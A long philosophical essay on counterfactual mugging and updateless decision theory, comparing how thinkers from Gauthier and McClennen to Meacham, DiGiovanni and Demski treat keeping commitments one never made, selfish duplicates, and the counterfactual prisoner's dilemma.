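Fallenstein first applies this to a mugging with higher stakes. Omega tosses a coin that had a 1/1,000 chance of landing heads, and it lands heads. You must choose H or T. If you choose H, Omega creates a benevolent artificial intelligence, and if you choose T, Omega destroys the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have predicted your choice and done the reverse. Before the toss, a policy of choosing T had a 999/1,000 chance of saving the world, compared with 1/1,000 for a policy of choosing H. The theory therefore recommends T, even though you know choosing it will destroy the world.

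In Fallenstein's version of Psy-Kosh's problem, Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same coin. After heads, it asks everyone to choose H or T, and the outcome is good only if they all choose H. After tails, it asks one person at random, and the outcome is good only if that person chooses T. If at least one person would choose T, and n is the number who would, the chance of a good outcome is 0.999 × n/1,000,000. This is highest when all million would choose T.

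But someone whom Omega asks was certain to be asked after heads and had a one-in-a-million chance of being asked after tails, so the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. If she assumes that the others will choose as she does, H seems to give a 99.9% chance of saving the world, compared with 0.1% before the toss.

Fallenstein calls this the "probably counterfactual mugging". In the ordinary mugging, you choose T for its benefits in a world that your observation has ruled out. Among the million, you choose T for its benefits in a group of worlds that is now very improbable, because your observation has ruled out nearly all of them.

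Fallenstein then turns to the puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky that inspired Psy-Kosh's. Omega makes a million copies of you. If the coin lands heads, they all wake in green rooms, and if it lands tails, only one does. Everyone in a green room chooses between H and T, with the same results as before. Some people would blame the appeal of H on a mistaken rule for self-locating belief. Fallenstein replies that in the two earlier problems, updating is plainly the correct way to form beliefs but still leads to the worse policy, so it would not be strange if T were right for the copies too.

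To explain why an excluded case should matter, Fallenstein uses the idea of an "l-zombie", a version of a person that exists as a possible computation but has no conscious experience. If the coin landed tails and Omega asked somebody else, the version of you that hears the question is an l-zombie. But the person Omega did ask reasons exactly as that version would, so by reasoning your way to T you also determine what she does. This argument depends mostly on the claim that the two of you reason alike. A CDT agent would answer that the other person's choice depends only on her own thinking.

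### Does the theory decide, or do the values?

The commenter who suggested a veil of ignorance for such theories objected more specifically that Fallenstein's mugging has only a good outcome and a bad one. A self-interested person distinguishes four outcomes, because each of the two could happen in his own world or in a world he knows he is not in. He may greatly prefer the good outcome in his own world and be indifferent between the two elsewhere. When Omega tells him that the coin landed heads, he chooses H and doesn't care that this makes the bad outcome more likely in the tails world.

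Fallenstein accepted that such a person should choose H and denied that this counts against the theory. What someone values is part of the problem, and a decision theory isn't meant to correct it. Even preferring the end of the world wouldn't count as a mistake under the theory. But the theory does make a difference once the values are fixed. An entirely selfless person who updates in the usual way chooses H because she thinks that this is now best for the world, while under the updateless theory she should choose T.

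Fallenstein also considered a stronger reading of the complaint, in which people who feel that they should update are perhaps expressing a preference. Their utility function would be an ordinary one, except that it assigns the same constant value K to every outcome in which the person deciding does not experience the decision. In Nesov's problem K cancels out, so an agent with these values acts as if it had updated and refuses to pay, like Dai's agent whose concern narrows. One of Fallenstein's two reasons for not adopting such values came from imagining being an l-zombie who could still influence the real world. Fallenstein reported that they would not entirely stop caring about that world in this situation, though a more selfish person might.

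The other reason was that the imitation breaks down when a decision affects whether the agent exists to experience anything. Suppose one policy gives you a life worth 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and another gives you a life worth 12 after tails and no life after heads. The first is worth 10 and the second is worth 6 + 0.5K, where K is the value assigned to having no life, so you should choose the second if K is above 8. Nothing in ordinary updating corresponds to K. This shows that updating and indifference are different, though it doesn't show that indifference is irrational.

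Wei Dai, less confident than Fallenstein, said in the same discussion that he was no longer sure UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because UDT seemed to him incompatible with selfishness. If you copy a UDT agent, both copies value the first copy's welfare equally, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human favours itself. He suspected that this sort of selfishness lies behind the intuition that one should choose H.

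### Is it really a counterfactual mugging?

Fallenstein is right that the two problems share a structure. In both, an act looks better in the cases that remain possible and does more damage in the cases that the agent has ruled out:

| Policy | Gain in the cases that remain | Loss in the excluded cases | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes instead of no, in Psy-Kosh's problem | $210 | $510 | −$150 |
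| Refuse instead of paying, in *Counterfactual Mugging* | $100 | $10,000 | −$4,950 |

However, the excluded cases matter for different reasons in the two problems. In Psy-Kosh's problem, they matter to you because you want the charity to do well whoever the deciders are. If each person has only a private payoff, she loses nothing when others are deciders, and the conflict disappears. In Nesov's problem, the excluded case matters to you because before the toss you might have been the winner. That remains true when the payer and the winner do not care about each other. In the story of the selfish simulation, Mira valued her promise at $4,950, and the listener still valued paying at −$50.

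Psy-Kosh's problem more closely resembles an agreement between separate people. The commenter who divided the credit also proposed the version of the mugging for two strangers. In that version, as with private payoffs, each person's plan agrees with her later choice, because Mira gains nothing by committing alone or by paying when Omega asks. Another reader likened it to a prisoner's dilemma in which Jimmy and Jenny may each take one piece of chocolate or give the other three.

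If the charity's supporters agree to say no, a CDT decider who trusts the others will keep the agreement without a contract, because breaking it would lower the expected donation from $700 to $10. By contrast, a CDT agent whom Omega asks for money will pay only if she faces a penalty for refusing.

The effect of caring about others also depends on whether they are in the actual outcome or in one that didn't happen. The ten people have a common stake because they care about the same children, and this makes the conflict possible. But a decider can also care about how the children would have fared had the coin or the draw gone differently. If she gives those other cases their earlier weights, she compares $550 with $700 and says no, even after learning that she is a decider. One commenter on Psy-Kosh's problem thought that both answers are right when people give them, provided that they care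 far more about children in their own branch of reality than in the others, though he didn't think that people should care in this way.

Someone who says no for the charity's sake may still refuse Omega as a selfish listener, because the excluded possibilities in the charity case contain children she wants to help, while those in Omega's case contain only a winner she doesn't care about.

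## Should an agent keep a commitment it never made?

Someone who hears "tails" in Nesov's problem would have promised to pay if she had known about the game beforehand. But she didn't know, so she promised nothing. A defender of the argument from commitment therefore has to explain why even a real promise would give her a reason to pay once paying only costs her money, and why a promise she would have made but didn't gives her the same reason.

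### Keeping a plan that no longer pays

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better if they harvested together. The farmer whose crops ripen later will help the first only if she expects him to help her the following week. He is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he is indifferent to her. Once she has helped him, helping her would only leave him worse off, so he won't do it if he judges each act only by its consequences. She can foresee this, so they both harvest alone.

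Gauthier concludes that the farmer is deliberating badly. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the effects of the acts it makes possible as well as the effects of the acts it selects. The farmer is a poor liar, so he can get help only by giving a sincere assurance, and he can give one only if he expects to keep it. If he is the kind of person who keeps his assurances, it is rational for him to return the help, even though another act would be better for him at that point.

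Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning, which will make you miserable for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin, so by morning you seem to have no reason to drink it. Gauthier says you should drink it anyway. If it were the only way to convince the scholar, you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch with a time lock set to release the toxin into your mouth. Deciding to drink it would get you the same million without the bad night.

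These cases resemble Omega's offer, and the farmer cares no more about his neighbour than Mira's successors care about each other. But the farmer has his harvest in and the drinker has a million dollars, whereas the person who hears "tails" has gained nothing. Gauthier allows an agent to commit to an act only if it expects performing the act to leave it better off than if it had made no commitment. On MacIntosh's (2022) summary of his view, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. After tails, someone who promised to pay and does so loses $100, and she would have lost nothing if she had not promised. Taken at face value, Gauthier's condition lets her break the promise even though she really made it.

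Parfit (2001) objects that past benefits don't justify acting on a commitment either. In his example, somebody has become disposed to ignore threats, and this once saved his life. Now he faces another threat, and will be blown to pieces unless he hands over a coconut. Gauthier's view implies that he should keep the coconut and die, because the disposition has done him more good than harm. Parfit admits that such a view has some appeal for promises, since we may feel bound to keep them if we have gained from being trustworthy. The person who pays Omega can't appeal to this reason.

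Edward McClennen defended a similar idea, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would otherwise prefer to do something else by then. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will abandon the plan and prepares for that. In the chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice*, McClennen notes that a sophisticated agent will sometimes pay an entrepreneur a modest fee for a service it could perform for itself, and so end up worse off however events turn out.

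Suppose a third party charges $10 to hold the contract that makes you pay Omega. A sophisticated agent who buys the contract ends up with $9,990 after heads and −$110 after tails. A resolute agent pays Omega without a contract, so it ends up with $10,000 or −$100, which is $10 better either way.

It is less clear why the resolute agent should still pay after tails. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, explains that McClennen thinks the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolution. According to Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent must be able to defend the plan both when it plans and when it chooses. The defence is that planning saves resources the agent values at both times. After tails, the resolute agent can say that it saved $10 on the contract. But if it refuses to pay and has no contract, it loses nothing.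 The defence therefore works only if the alternative was to buy a contract, and nobody in Nesov's problem could buy one.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Christopher Meacham's proposal requires no earlier plan. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) starts with a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece determines whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she does better to take each one, whatever she does about the rest. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after a hundred pieces, she would have ended up with almost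 1.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't blame decision theory for this, because Eve would have avoided the loss if she had been able to bind herself to stop. Meacham turns their defence into the general principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle because an Eve who can bind herself is in a different situation. Being omniscient would help her too, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. The defence would be fair if every theory led Eve to disaster when she couldn't bind herself, but some don't.

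In another of his examples, an EDT agent can expect to lose money because of what she learns. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, she bets on the Red Sox because winning that bet pays more. If she hears that she will lose, she also bets on the Red Sox because losing that bet costs less. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while someone who ignores the predictor and always bets on the Yankees can expect to gain $7.

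Meacham proposes a rule that he calls cohesive decision theory. A strategy S assigns an act to every decision the agent might face. Its cohesive expected utility is

the sum over all worlds w of ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S, and iu(w) is the initial utility it assigns to w. There are causal and evidential versions, depending on how one reads "on the supposition". The agent finds the best strategy and performs the act that the strategy assigns to its present situation. In Nesov's problem, the initial credence in heads is one half, so the best strategy includes paying after tails.

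The agent can follow this rule without willpower, foresight or an earlier decision. Meacham contrasts the rule with the theories of Gauthier and McClennen on this point. The agent still takes account of what it learns, because a strategy can assign different acts to different evidence, but the evidence never changes which strategy is best.

The rule has some odd consequences. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the company at a bar but will probably start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go. Meacham also counts it against the evidential version that people should leave a visible $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and paying Omega seems at least as strange.

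For agents who do not care about each other, the answer depends on whose utilities go into the formula. Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current utilities but keeps the initial credences, averaging over what the agent now thinks those credences might have been. An agent that wants the same thing before and after the toss should pay under both versions. But the selfish Mira wanted money for whoever she turned out to be, while the listener who hears "tails" wants it only for herself. Paying is worth $4,950 by Mira's initial utilities but −$50 by the listener's current ones, which give the prize no value, so under the second version the listener should refuse.

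One of Meacham's arguments for cohesive decision theory also doesn't apply to the selfish listener. He thinks an agent who follows a good decision rule should not be able to look ahead and see a better pattern of behaviour than the one the rule will produce. But he applies this test only to agents who expect their utilities to stay the same. If you care about everyone's happiness now but expect to care only about money later, you will now dislike what any sensible rule would have you do later, and that isn't a flaw in the rule. The selfish listener's values have changed in a similar way.

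He also suggests a global rule for coordinating different people. Each agent ranks plans that assign a strategy to every possible agent, then carries out its own part of the best plan. This rule can't replace an agreement between people who want different things. It wouldn't get Mira and Tom, the strangers from the earlier story, to pay for each other's sake, because if Mira ranks the plans by her own selfish utilities, the best one has Tom paying and Mira refusing. That plan is worth $5,000 to her, compared with $4,950 if both pay.

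### Preferring ways of deciding that one endorses in advance

Someone on LessWrong who leaned towards paying Omega asked what justified it. He accepted that he would have committed to paying, but did not see why that mattered when he had made no commitment. He contrasted this with Newcomb's problem, where someone who acts as if she had committed to taking one box finds the million there, because she was in effect committed all along. In counterfactual mugging, someone who learns that the coin landed tails would rather not have been committed, and refusing to pay means that she wasn't.

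One participant replied that decision theory is thinking we do ahead of time. When we consider Omega's offer in the abstract, we don't know how any coin will land, and we can see that payers do better on average. If a way of deciding would make us want to commit in advance and then want to break the commitment, that is a reason to prefer another. An agent that updates could object that it should judge a way of deciding by how well it does in the situation at hand. But the agent already decides by that standard, so it would just be approving of itself. A CDT agent could justify CDT the same way.

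The questioner thought this reply was circular too, because the average includes the world where the coin landed heads, and they were arguing about whether that world matters. He agreed that one should prepare for future muggings, but he was asking about a present one that nobody had prepared for. The other participant thought this made too much of a single case. An agent has to learn how to make decisions, and it may refuse a few muggings before it settles on paying, but it shouldn't refuse forever. The questioner answered that if you are only ever mugged once, this sounds like permission to refuse.

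The precommitment argument gives people who think about Omega in advance a good reason to become the kind of person who pays. If they succeed, they will pay when Omega comes and approve of doing so. But the argument doesn't show that someone who first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and has no settled way of deciding, makes a mistake by refusing to pay.

The questioner also gave a version with higher stakes, in which Omega asks you to lose a hand and would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. A commitment you never made then seems a poor reason to lose your hand. The reply was that it could just as well have been your life at stake, so it is still a good deal. This is the same argument as before, but fewer people will find it persuasive when it means losing a hand.

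They might pay $100 simply because they aren't sure who is right. The questioner mentioned that even a 1/50 chance of being wrong to refuse would be enough. If paying is worth $4,950 on one view and −$100 on the other, the sum is

0.02 × $4,950 − 0.98 × $100 = $1

so 1/50 is only just enough. He set this argument aside because it helps someone who is actually facing Omega but doesn't tell us which view is correct.

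### The time-slice objection

Anthony DiGiovanni argues against updateless decision theory using time-slice rationality, Brian Hedden's view, which Adlam also drew on. He treats you before and after an event as two decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence. On his view, the later one chooses a single act, not a sequence of acts, and she should choose the act that is best by her own evidence. If the two lose money between them, the loss results from two people's decisions, and neither person controls both.

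On this view, the earlier person should treat the later one much like anyone else whose behaviour she can predict. She may refuse a bet that the later person would handle badly. If she can bind the later person, she should, and the binding then explains why the later person complies, without any need for updateless decision theory. But DiGiovanni denies that intending is a form of binding. Intending that your later self will pay doesn't oblige her to pay, just as announcing your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

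Everyday resolutions seem to count against this, because people do go to the gym after resolving to go. DiGiovanni answers that other forces help them follow through. Once you have made yourself set out, exercising is easier than turning back, and if you promised to keep a friend's secret, your conscience makes telling it unpleasant. He can't imagine feeling any similar pressure to leave behind money that he can see in an open box.

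DiGiovanni also answers Gauthier's point about the couch. Joe Carlsmith made a similar point about Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert and will get a lift only if the driver predicts that he will pay on reaching the city. The hitchhiker would be willing to set up a bomb that blows off his arm if he doesn't pay, so Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni responds by imagining that your mother, who values your life as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver is frail and harmless, and demands that she burn $5. The rescue was worth far more than $5 to her, but it has already happened, and burning the money would do nothing for you. He thinks you are in the same position as your mother once you reach the city.

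The natural reply is that a decision can bind someone without forcing her. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that someone who acts on a past decision is still in rational control of what she does. The decision seems to have rational authority over her later conduct. If so, your past decisions concern you in a way that they don't concern your mother. This reply needs an actual decision, though, so it might help Mira, who promised before the toss, but not the person in Nesov's problem who learns of the game and the result together.

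DiGiovanni considers the objection that the later person is choosing a policy, and that the best policy is to pay. He replies that paying is best only from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't yet know the result, and she does know it. He says that preferring the earlier viewpoint assumes updatelessness is correct. Meacham makes the opposite complaint about people who ask why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by its initial credences. If by "reasonable" they just mean best by current credences, they have assumed that standard decision theory is correct.

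Both complaints seem fair. Meacham would decide by asking which theory gives the intuitively right advice in particular cases. Satan's apple is a good case for him, because Eve wants the same thing throughout and learns nothing that should change her mind, yet she ends up worse off by the standards she holds at every moment. Someone who refuses Omega after tails is not worse off by the standards she has then. So one can agree that Eve should coordinate with her later selves and still think that nobody should pay Omega.

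DiGiovanni points out that people appeal to updatelessness even when no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind anyone. The point applies to the version in which Omega creates Mira and Tom after the toss. Meacham can reply that the initial credences need not have belonged to anybody. They could be the credences that an agent ought to have if it had no evidence, which he calls "ur-priors". But an agent with no evidence doesn't know who it is, so it isn't clear what it would mean for it to want money only for itself. Defenders of this reply also can't say that you would have promised to pay, since nobody who lacked all evidence has ever been in a position to make promises.

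DiGiovanni grants that it may be sensible to convince yourself in advance that updatelessness is rational, if that makes you behave in a way that predictors reward. But he worries that people may overestimate how firmly they have committed themselves. If they could still have decided otherwise, they may be taking the losses that come with a commitment without getting its benefits.

### Which earlier viewpoint counts?

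In Nesov's version, the earlier viewpoint seems easy to identify because everyone gives a fair coin the same probability before the toss. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), by LessWrong member MBlume, removes this agreement by replacing the coin with an urn that contains either a red marble or a blue one. If the marble is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units of utility, provided that you would have given up 1,000 if it were blue. Omega looks and finds that it is blue. You have studied the urn for much of your life, and your estimate of the probability has gone up and down. Without your knowledge, other people have been running a prediction market on the marble's colour, and Omega now shows you a chart of the prices.

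If p is the probability of red, a policy of paying is worth

1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 1,000

In a year when you put p at 0.6, committing to pay had an expected gain of 200, so you would have committed. In a year when you put it at 0.4, committing had an expected loss of 200, so you would have declined. You made no commitment in either year, and it isn't clear which earlier self you should now obey.

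One reader proposed using all the information you have. You now know that the marble is blue, so p is zero and you would never pay. Another reader said that the relevant probability is the one that holds before Omega reveals the colour, but admitted that it is hard to say exactly what information this includes. With Nesov's amounts, the choice of viewpoint seldom matters, because paying is the better policy whenever the probability of winning is above 1/101. It matters a lot when the stakes are even or when the result is nearly certain from some of the possible viewpoints.

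The difficulty is worse if Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a forum post by Abram Demski, imagined Omega saying that it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if you would have given it $1 otherwise. The second prime is 3, so the bet is attractive only if you judge it by what you believed before you knew any arithmetic. The commenter suggested judging it by what Omega knew when it chose the question. Demski objected that this could lead you into bad deals, such as giving up $10 for $1 million in a world that only Omega had thought likely. That deal is worth taking only if you yourself had earlier given the other world a probability of more than about 1 in 100,000.

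They agreed that it matters how Omega picks its statements. If it looks for complicated falsehoods, it will never have to pay anyone, so you should refuse to pay even if you can't tell whether the statement is false. If it is equally likely to pick a truth, then paying may be part of a good policy, even when the statement it picks is obviously absurd.

A real commitment avoids much of this trouble. Mira made her promise when she knew about Omega but not the result of the coin toss, so we can use her probabilities at that time to judge whether the promise was worth making. If nobody made a promise, we have to choose the viewpoint from which to judge.

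### The predictor who rewards refusal

The choice of viewpoint also determines how much weight to give other predictors, such as No-mega, the rival from Nesov's thread who rewards people who would have refused Omega. Another commenter invented a predictor that gives $1 million to people who have made no commitment about Omega and empties the bank accounts of those who have committed to paying. Even ignoring the emptied accounts, someone who has met neither Omega nor this predictor should become a payer only if meeting Omega is more than 202 times as likely as meeting the predictor.

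As before, anyone who replies that only Omega has appeared is using that evidence but ignoring the result of the toss, and needs a reason to treat the two differently. Saying that you would commit to paying only in the exact situation Nesov describes doesn't help either, because No-mega bases its reward on what you would do in that situation.

Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a similar reversal called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor gives a million dollars to people disposed to take both boxes. He finds it completely analogous to the original problem. If he is right, we can't show that a disposition is rational just by describing somebody who rewards it.

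A commenter on the forum post *In defense of open-minded UDT* imagines lizards who reward only agents that always reject counterfactual muggings in other worlds, and adds that the lizards' offer is arguably a counterfactual mugging itself. An agent who gives up Omega's bet to please the lizards accepts a loss in this world for a reward in another. A supporter of updatelessness can therefore say that such predictors are no objection in principle, since they only add more bets to the calculation. That seems right, but whether to pay then depends on how probable the lizards were from a viewpoint that is hard to specify.

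The conclusion that one should pay follows only from a viewpoint at which the agent knows that Omega is present and honest, and knows the rules of the game, but doesn't yet know the result of the toss. If the agents are selfish, the viewpoint must also come before the agent cares only about the person who heard "tails". Mira's viewpoint met these conditions when she made her promise. If an agent never made a promise, choosing a viewpoint because it meets them looks like working backward from the conclusion that the agent should pay.

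### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Two LessWrong members independently devised a variant that seems to support paying without any dispute about viewpoints. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result, and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It also gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the other result.

| Policy | You receive after heads | You receive after tails | Average |
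|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after both results | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma between you and the version of you who saw the other result. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, refusing saves you $100, whatever you would have done after the other result. But if you always refuse for this reason, you get nothing, while people who always pay get $9,900.

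One of the inventors took this as a counterexample to the principle that you should consider only possibilities consistent with what you know. If you follow the principle after heads, you ignore what you would have done after tails, and you do badly in the actual world. He concluded that we should evaluate policies rather than single acts, which would also make it natural to pay in Nesov's problem.

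Evaluating policies isn't enough, however. Suppose an agent compares whole policies by what they yield in the world it finds itself in. After heads, it prefers to pay only after tails, because this policy yields $10,000 instead of $9,900, so it refuses to pay. After tails, it prefers to pay only after heads, so it refuses then too. It gets $0 whichever way the coin lands. To get the $9,900, it must either go back to the probabilities it had before the toss or recognise that its two choices are linked.

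A critic on the forum argued that the link is enough. Suppose you hear "heads", and let r be the amount by which your paying raises the probability that Omega predicted payment after tails. For an EDT agent, paying is worth

r × $10,000 − $100

which is positive if r is above one percentage point. The agent has updated on the result, and it need not care at all about anyone in the tails world. It pays because its payment is good evidence that it will get $10,000 in the actual world. The critic compared this with a prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a room of a different colour, since a difference in colour gives the twins no reason to choose differently. A CDT agent still refuses both times, because its payment doesn't cause the prediction.

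In Nesov's problem, an agent who hears "tails" can't get any prize in the actual world. Its payment may be perfect evidence that Omega would have paid it after heads, but the gain is r × $0, so paying is worth −$100 however strong the link is. One can therefore consistently pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse in the original problem. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma shows that what you would have done in another situation can affect what you get in this one. To pay in the original problem, you also need to value money you would have received in the other situation.

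The inventor accepted this and tried to break the link by having Omega ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that a willingness to pay after heads no longer guarantees a willingness to pay after tails. An EDT agent should still pay the $200 if doing so raises the probability that it would have paid the $100 by more than two percentage points, and most people who would pay $200 for a chance at $10,000 would also pay $100. Only an agent whose choices at the two prices were almost unrelated would need another reason to pay.

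He also doubted that there was a reasonable position between ignoring the other branches of reality and giving them full weight. A reader suggested giving the branches you are no longer in a weight that shrinks with each step back, perhaps by half each time. With Nesov's amounts, you would pay if the heads branch had more than 1% of the weight of your own, so halving its weight once would not stop you. Such a rule may be arbitrary, but it is a position in between. Giving excluded branches no weight is also coherent, as long as you recognise that Omega's prediction about your behaviour in them can affect your own payoff.

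### When the gains go to the person who decides

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes more generally between all-upside and mixed-upside cases. In all-upside cases, the agent does better in its actual situation by choosing as its earlier self would have wanted. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. If it works this out and then takes both boxes, a predictor that expected this will have left one of them empty. In mixed-upside cases such as Nesov's problem, the gains go to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes are real when it decides. Whether those gains outweigh the loss depends on the earlier probabilities.

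A commenter thought the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. The commenter saw the difference as whether your choice affects your being in the situation at all. You exist in Nesov's problem whatever you do, but in Agent Simulates Predictor, a different choice can mean that your situation never arises. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. In an all-upside case, a commitment rules out some possibilities and is certainly an improvement, while in a mixed-upside case it is a gamble.

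In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, if your choices after heads and after tails always match, paying leaves you $9,900 better off than refusing however the coin lands, so you don't have to decide which earlier viewpoint counts. If your choices can differ, the earlier probabilities matter again. Suppose the coin had a probability h of landing heads. A policy of paying only after tails has an expected value of $10,000h − $100(1 − h), which is more than $9,900 when h is above 100/101. With a coin that biased, an updateless agent should refuse after heads, even though always paying would guarantee it $9,900.

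Demski thinks one can construct decision theories that handle all-upside cases well without paying in mixed-upside ones, but he doubts that any natural theory would do the reverse. Time-slice rationality also doesn't rule out paying in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, since an EDT agent who has just heard the result can see that paying is best from its present perspective. Only a mixed-upside case can show that someone should keep a commitment she never made.

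Whether the agents care about each other also doesn't matter in the all-upside form of the game. The coin decides whether Omega asks Mira or Tom, who are selfish duplicates, to pay. The one it asks gets $10,000 if the other would have paid. If Mira uses EDT and thinks her choice is strong evidence of Tom's, she pays because she expects to get the money herself. If they were unrelated strangers instead, her choice would be almost no evidence of his, so she would refuse.

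The listener in the story of the selfish simulation can't gain in this way, because any prize would go to a Mira she doesn't care about. No matter how closely her choice matches anyone else's, only the Mira who made the promise ever had a reason to want her to pay.

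## What do the answers imply for theories of rational choice?

Someone might be willing to pay Omega after "tails" for at least two reasons. On the rule reading, she wants money like anybody else, but she pays because rationality requires her to follow the policy that was best by her earlier probabilities. On the preference reading, she pays because she still cares about the person who would have heard "heads", and someone who refuses has stopped caring about that person. People who refuse are making a mistake if the rule reading is right, but they may just want different things from those who pay if the preference reading is right.

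We can't tell which reading is correct by watching what people do. Multiply the probability that an agent gives to a branch by the value it puts on a dollar there, and call the result the weight of that branch. Paying is then worth

weight of heads × $10,000 − weight of tails × $100

An EDT agent that hears "tails" gives heads no weight because it now gives heads no probability. Dai's agent whose concern narrows still gives heads a probability of one half, but places no value on a dollar there. Both refuse to pay, and an observer can't tell from the refusal which reason an agent has. Likewise, if someone pays, an observer can infer only that she gives heads more than 1% of the weight she gives tails.

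### Keeping a secret

The rule reading seems natural in the card game that Demski and Garrabrant consider equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice loses p² dollars when Bob puts the probability of a high card at p, and she may show him her card first. Suppose she always hides a high card and shows a low one with probability s. She then hides her card with probability 1 − s/2, and Bob, who reasons well about her, puts the probability that a hidden card is high at 1/(2 − s). Her average loss is

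(1 − s/2) × 1/(2 − s)² = 1/(4 − 2s)

Her average loss is 25 cents if she never shows a low card, 33 cents if she shows half of them and 50 cents if she shows them all. The more often she shows a low card, the more confident Bob can be that a hidden card is high, and the more she loses when she draws a high card.

Alice plays only once, so she has no reputation to protect. She sees a reason to hide a low card only if she considers what Bob would have believed if she had drawn a high one. Demski and Garrabrant call this an observation counterfactual. A UDT agent does what its earlier self would have committed to do, so it considers such counterfactuals and can keep secrets that an updating agent reveals.

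The preference reading fits the same game. Let v be the value that Alice, holding a low card, puts on a dollar lost by the Alice who would have held a high one. Hiding low cards costs her 25 cents and would have saved the other Alice 75 cents, so she should hide the card if v is above 1/3. If the dealer instead gives low cards to Alice and high cards to her sister, whom she doesn't care about, v is zero and Alice shows every card she gets. Few people would accuse her of failing to keep a secret, because the secret is her sister's. The original game is persuasive partly because we assume that Alice minds losing money whichever card she draws.

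Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the rule makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise, whereas an agent that is smaller than the world it lives in will keep thinking of new possibilities. Alice knows the rules before she draws a card, but someone who has never imagined a being like Omega has no earlier opinion about the game to consult.

### Separating updating from causation

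An updateless theory might recommend paying because it doesn't take into account how the coin landed, or because it makes unusual assumptions about what a choice can affect. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish these two explanations using mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A mechanised graph adds, for each variable, a node representing the mechanism that determines it. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which fixes what the agent does after each possible observation.

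In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule influences both its act and the prediction. A CDT agent imagines intervening on the act alone, which breaks the act's dependence on the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. An EDT agent treats the act as evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction. If both boxes are transparent, however, an EDT agent can already see what the predictor did, so its act gives it no further evidence about the prediction. An updateless agent evaluates the rule without conditioning on what it has seen, so it still considers the rule's influence on the prediction.

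If two transparent boxes hold $1,000 and a possible $1 million, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, CDT and EDT agents earn $11,000 on average. An agent committed to leaving the $1,000 whenever it sees the million earns $990,010 on average.

The other question is what changes when an agent's rule changes. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who runs the same source code. Changing your rule could mean altering only the physical machine that you are, which leaves your twin the same, or altering what the code outputs wherever it runs, which changes your twin too. MacDermott and colleagues call the second notion logical causation. They describe functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, as combining updatelessness with logical causation.

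| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Defect |
| EDT | Take one box | Take both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT with updating | Take one box | Take both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Take one box | Take one box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | Take one box | Take one box | Cooperate |
| FDT | Take one box | Take one box | Cooperate |

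Only the updateless theories, whatever their view of causation, recommend leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box. Updating makes no difference in the game against the twin, because neither player observes anything before choosing.

MacDermott and colleagues don't apply the graphs to Nesov's problem, but their result holds there too. Omega's prediction depends on the agent's rule, so even an updateless CDT agent pays, and justifying the payment doesn't require logical causation. Causation matters more when Mira and Tom are duplicates and the coin decides which of them Omega asks. Updateless CDT counts only the physical effects of Mira's rule, which don't include what Tom does, so it recommends that a selfish Mira refuse. FDT and updateless EDT also count Tom's matching rule, so they can recommend paying.

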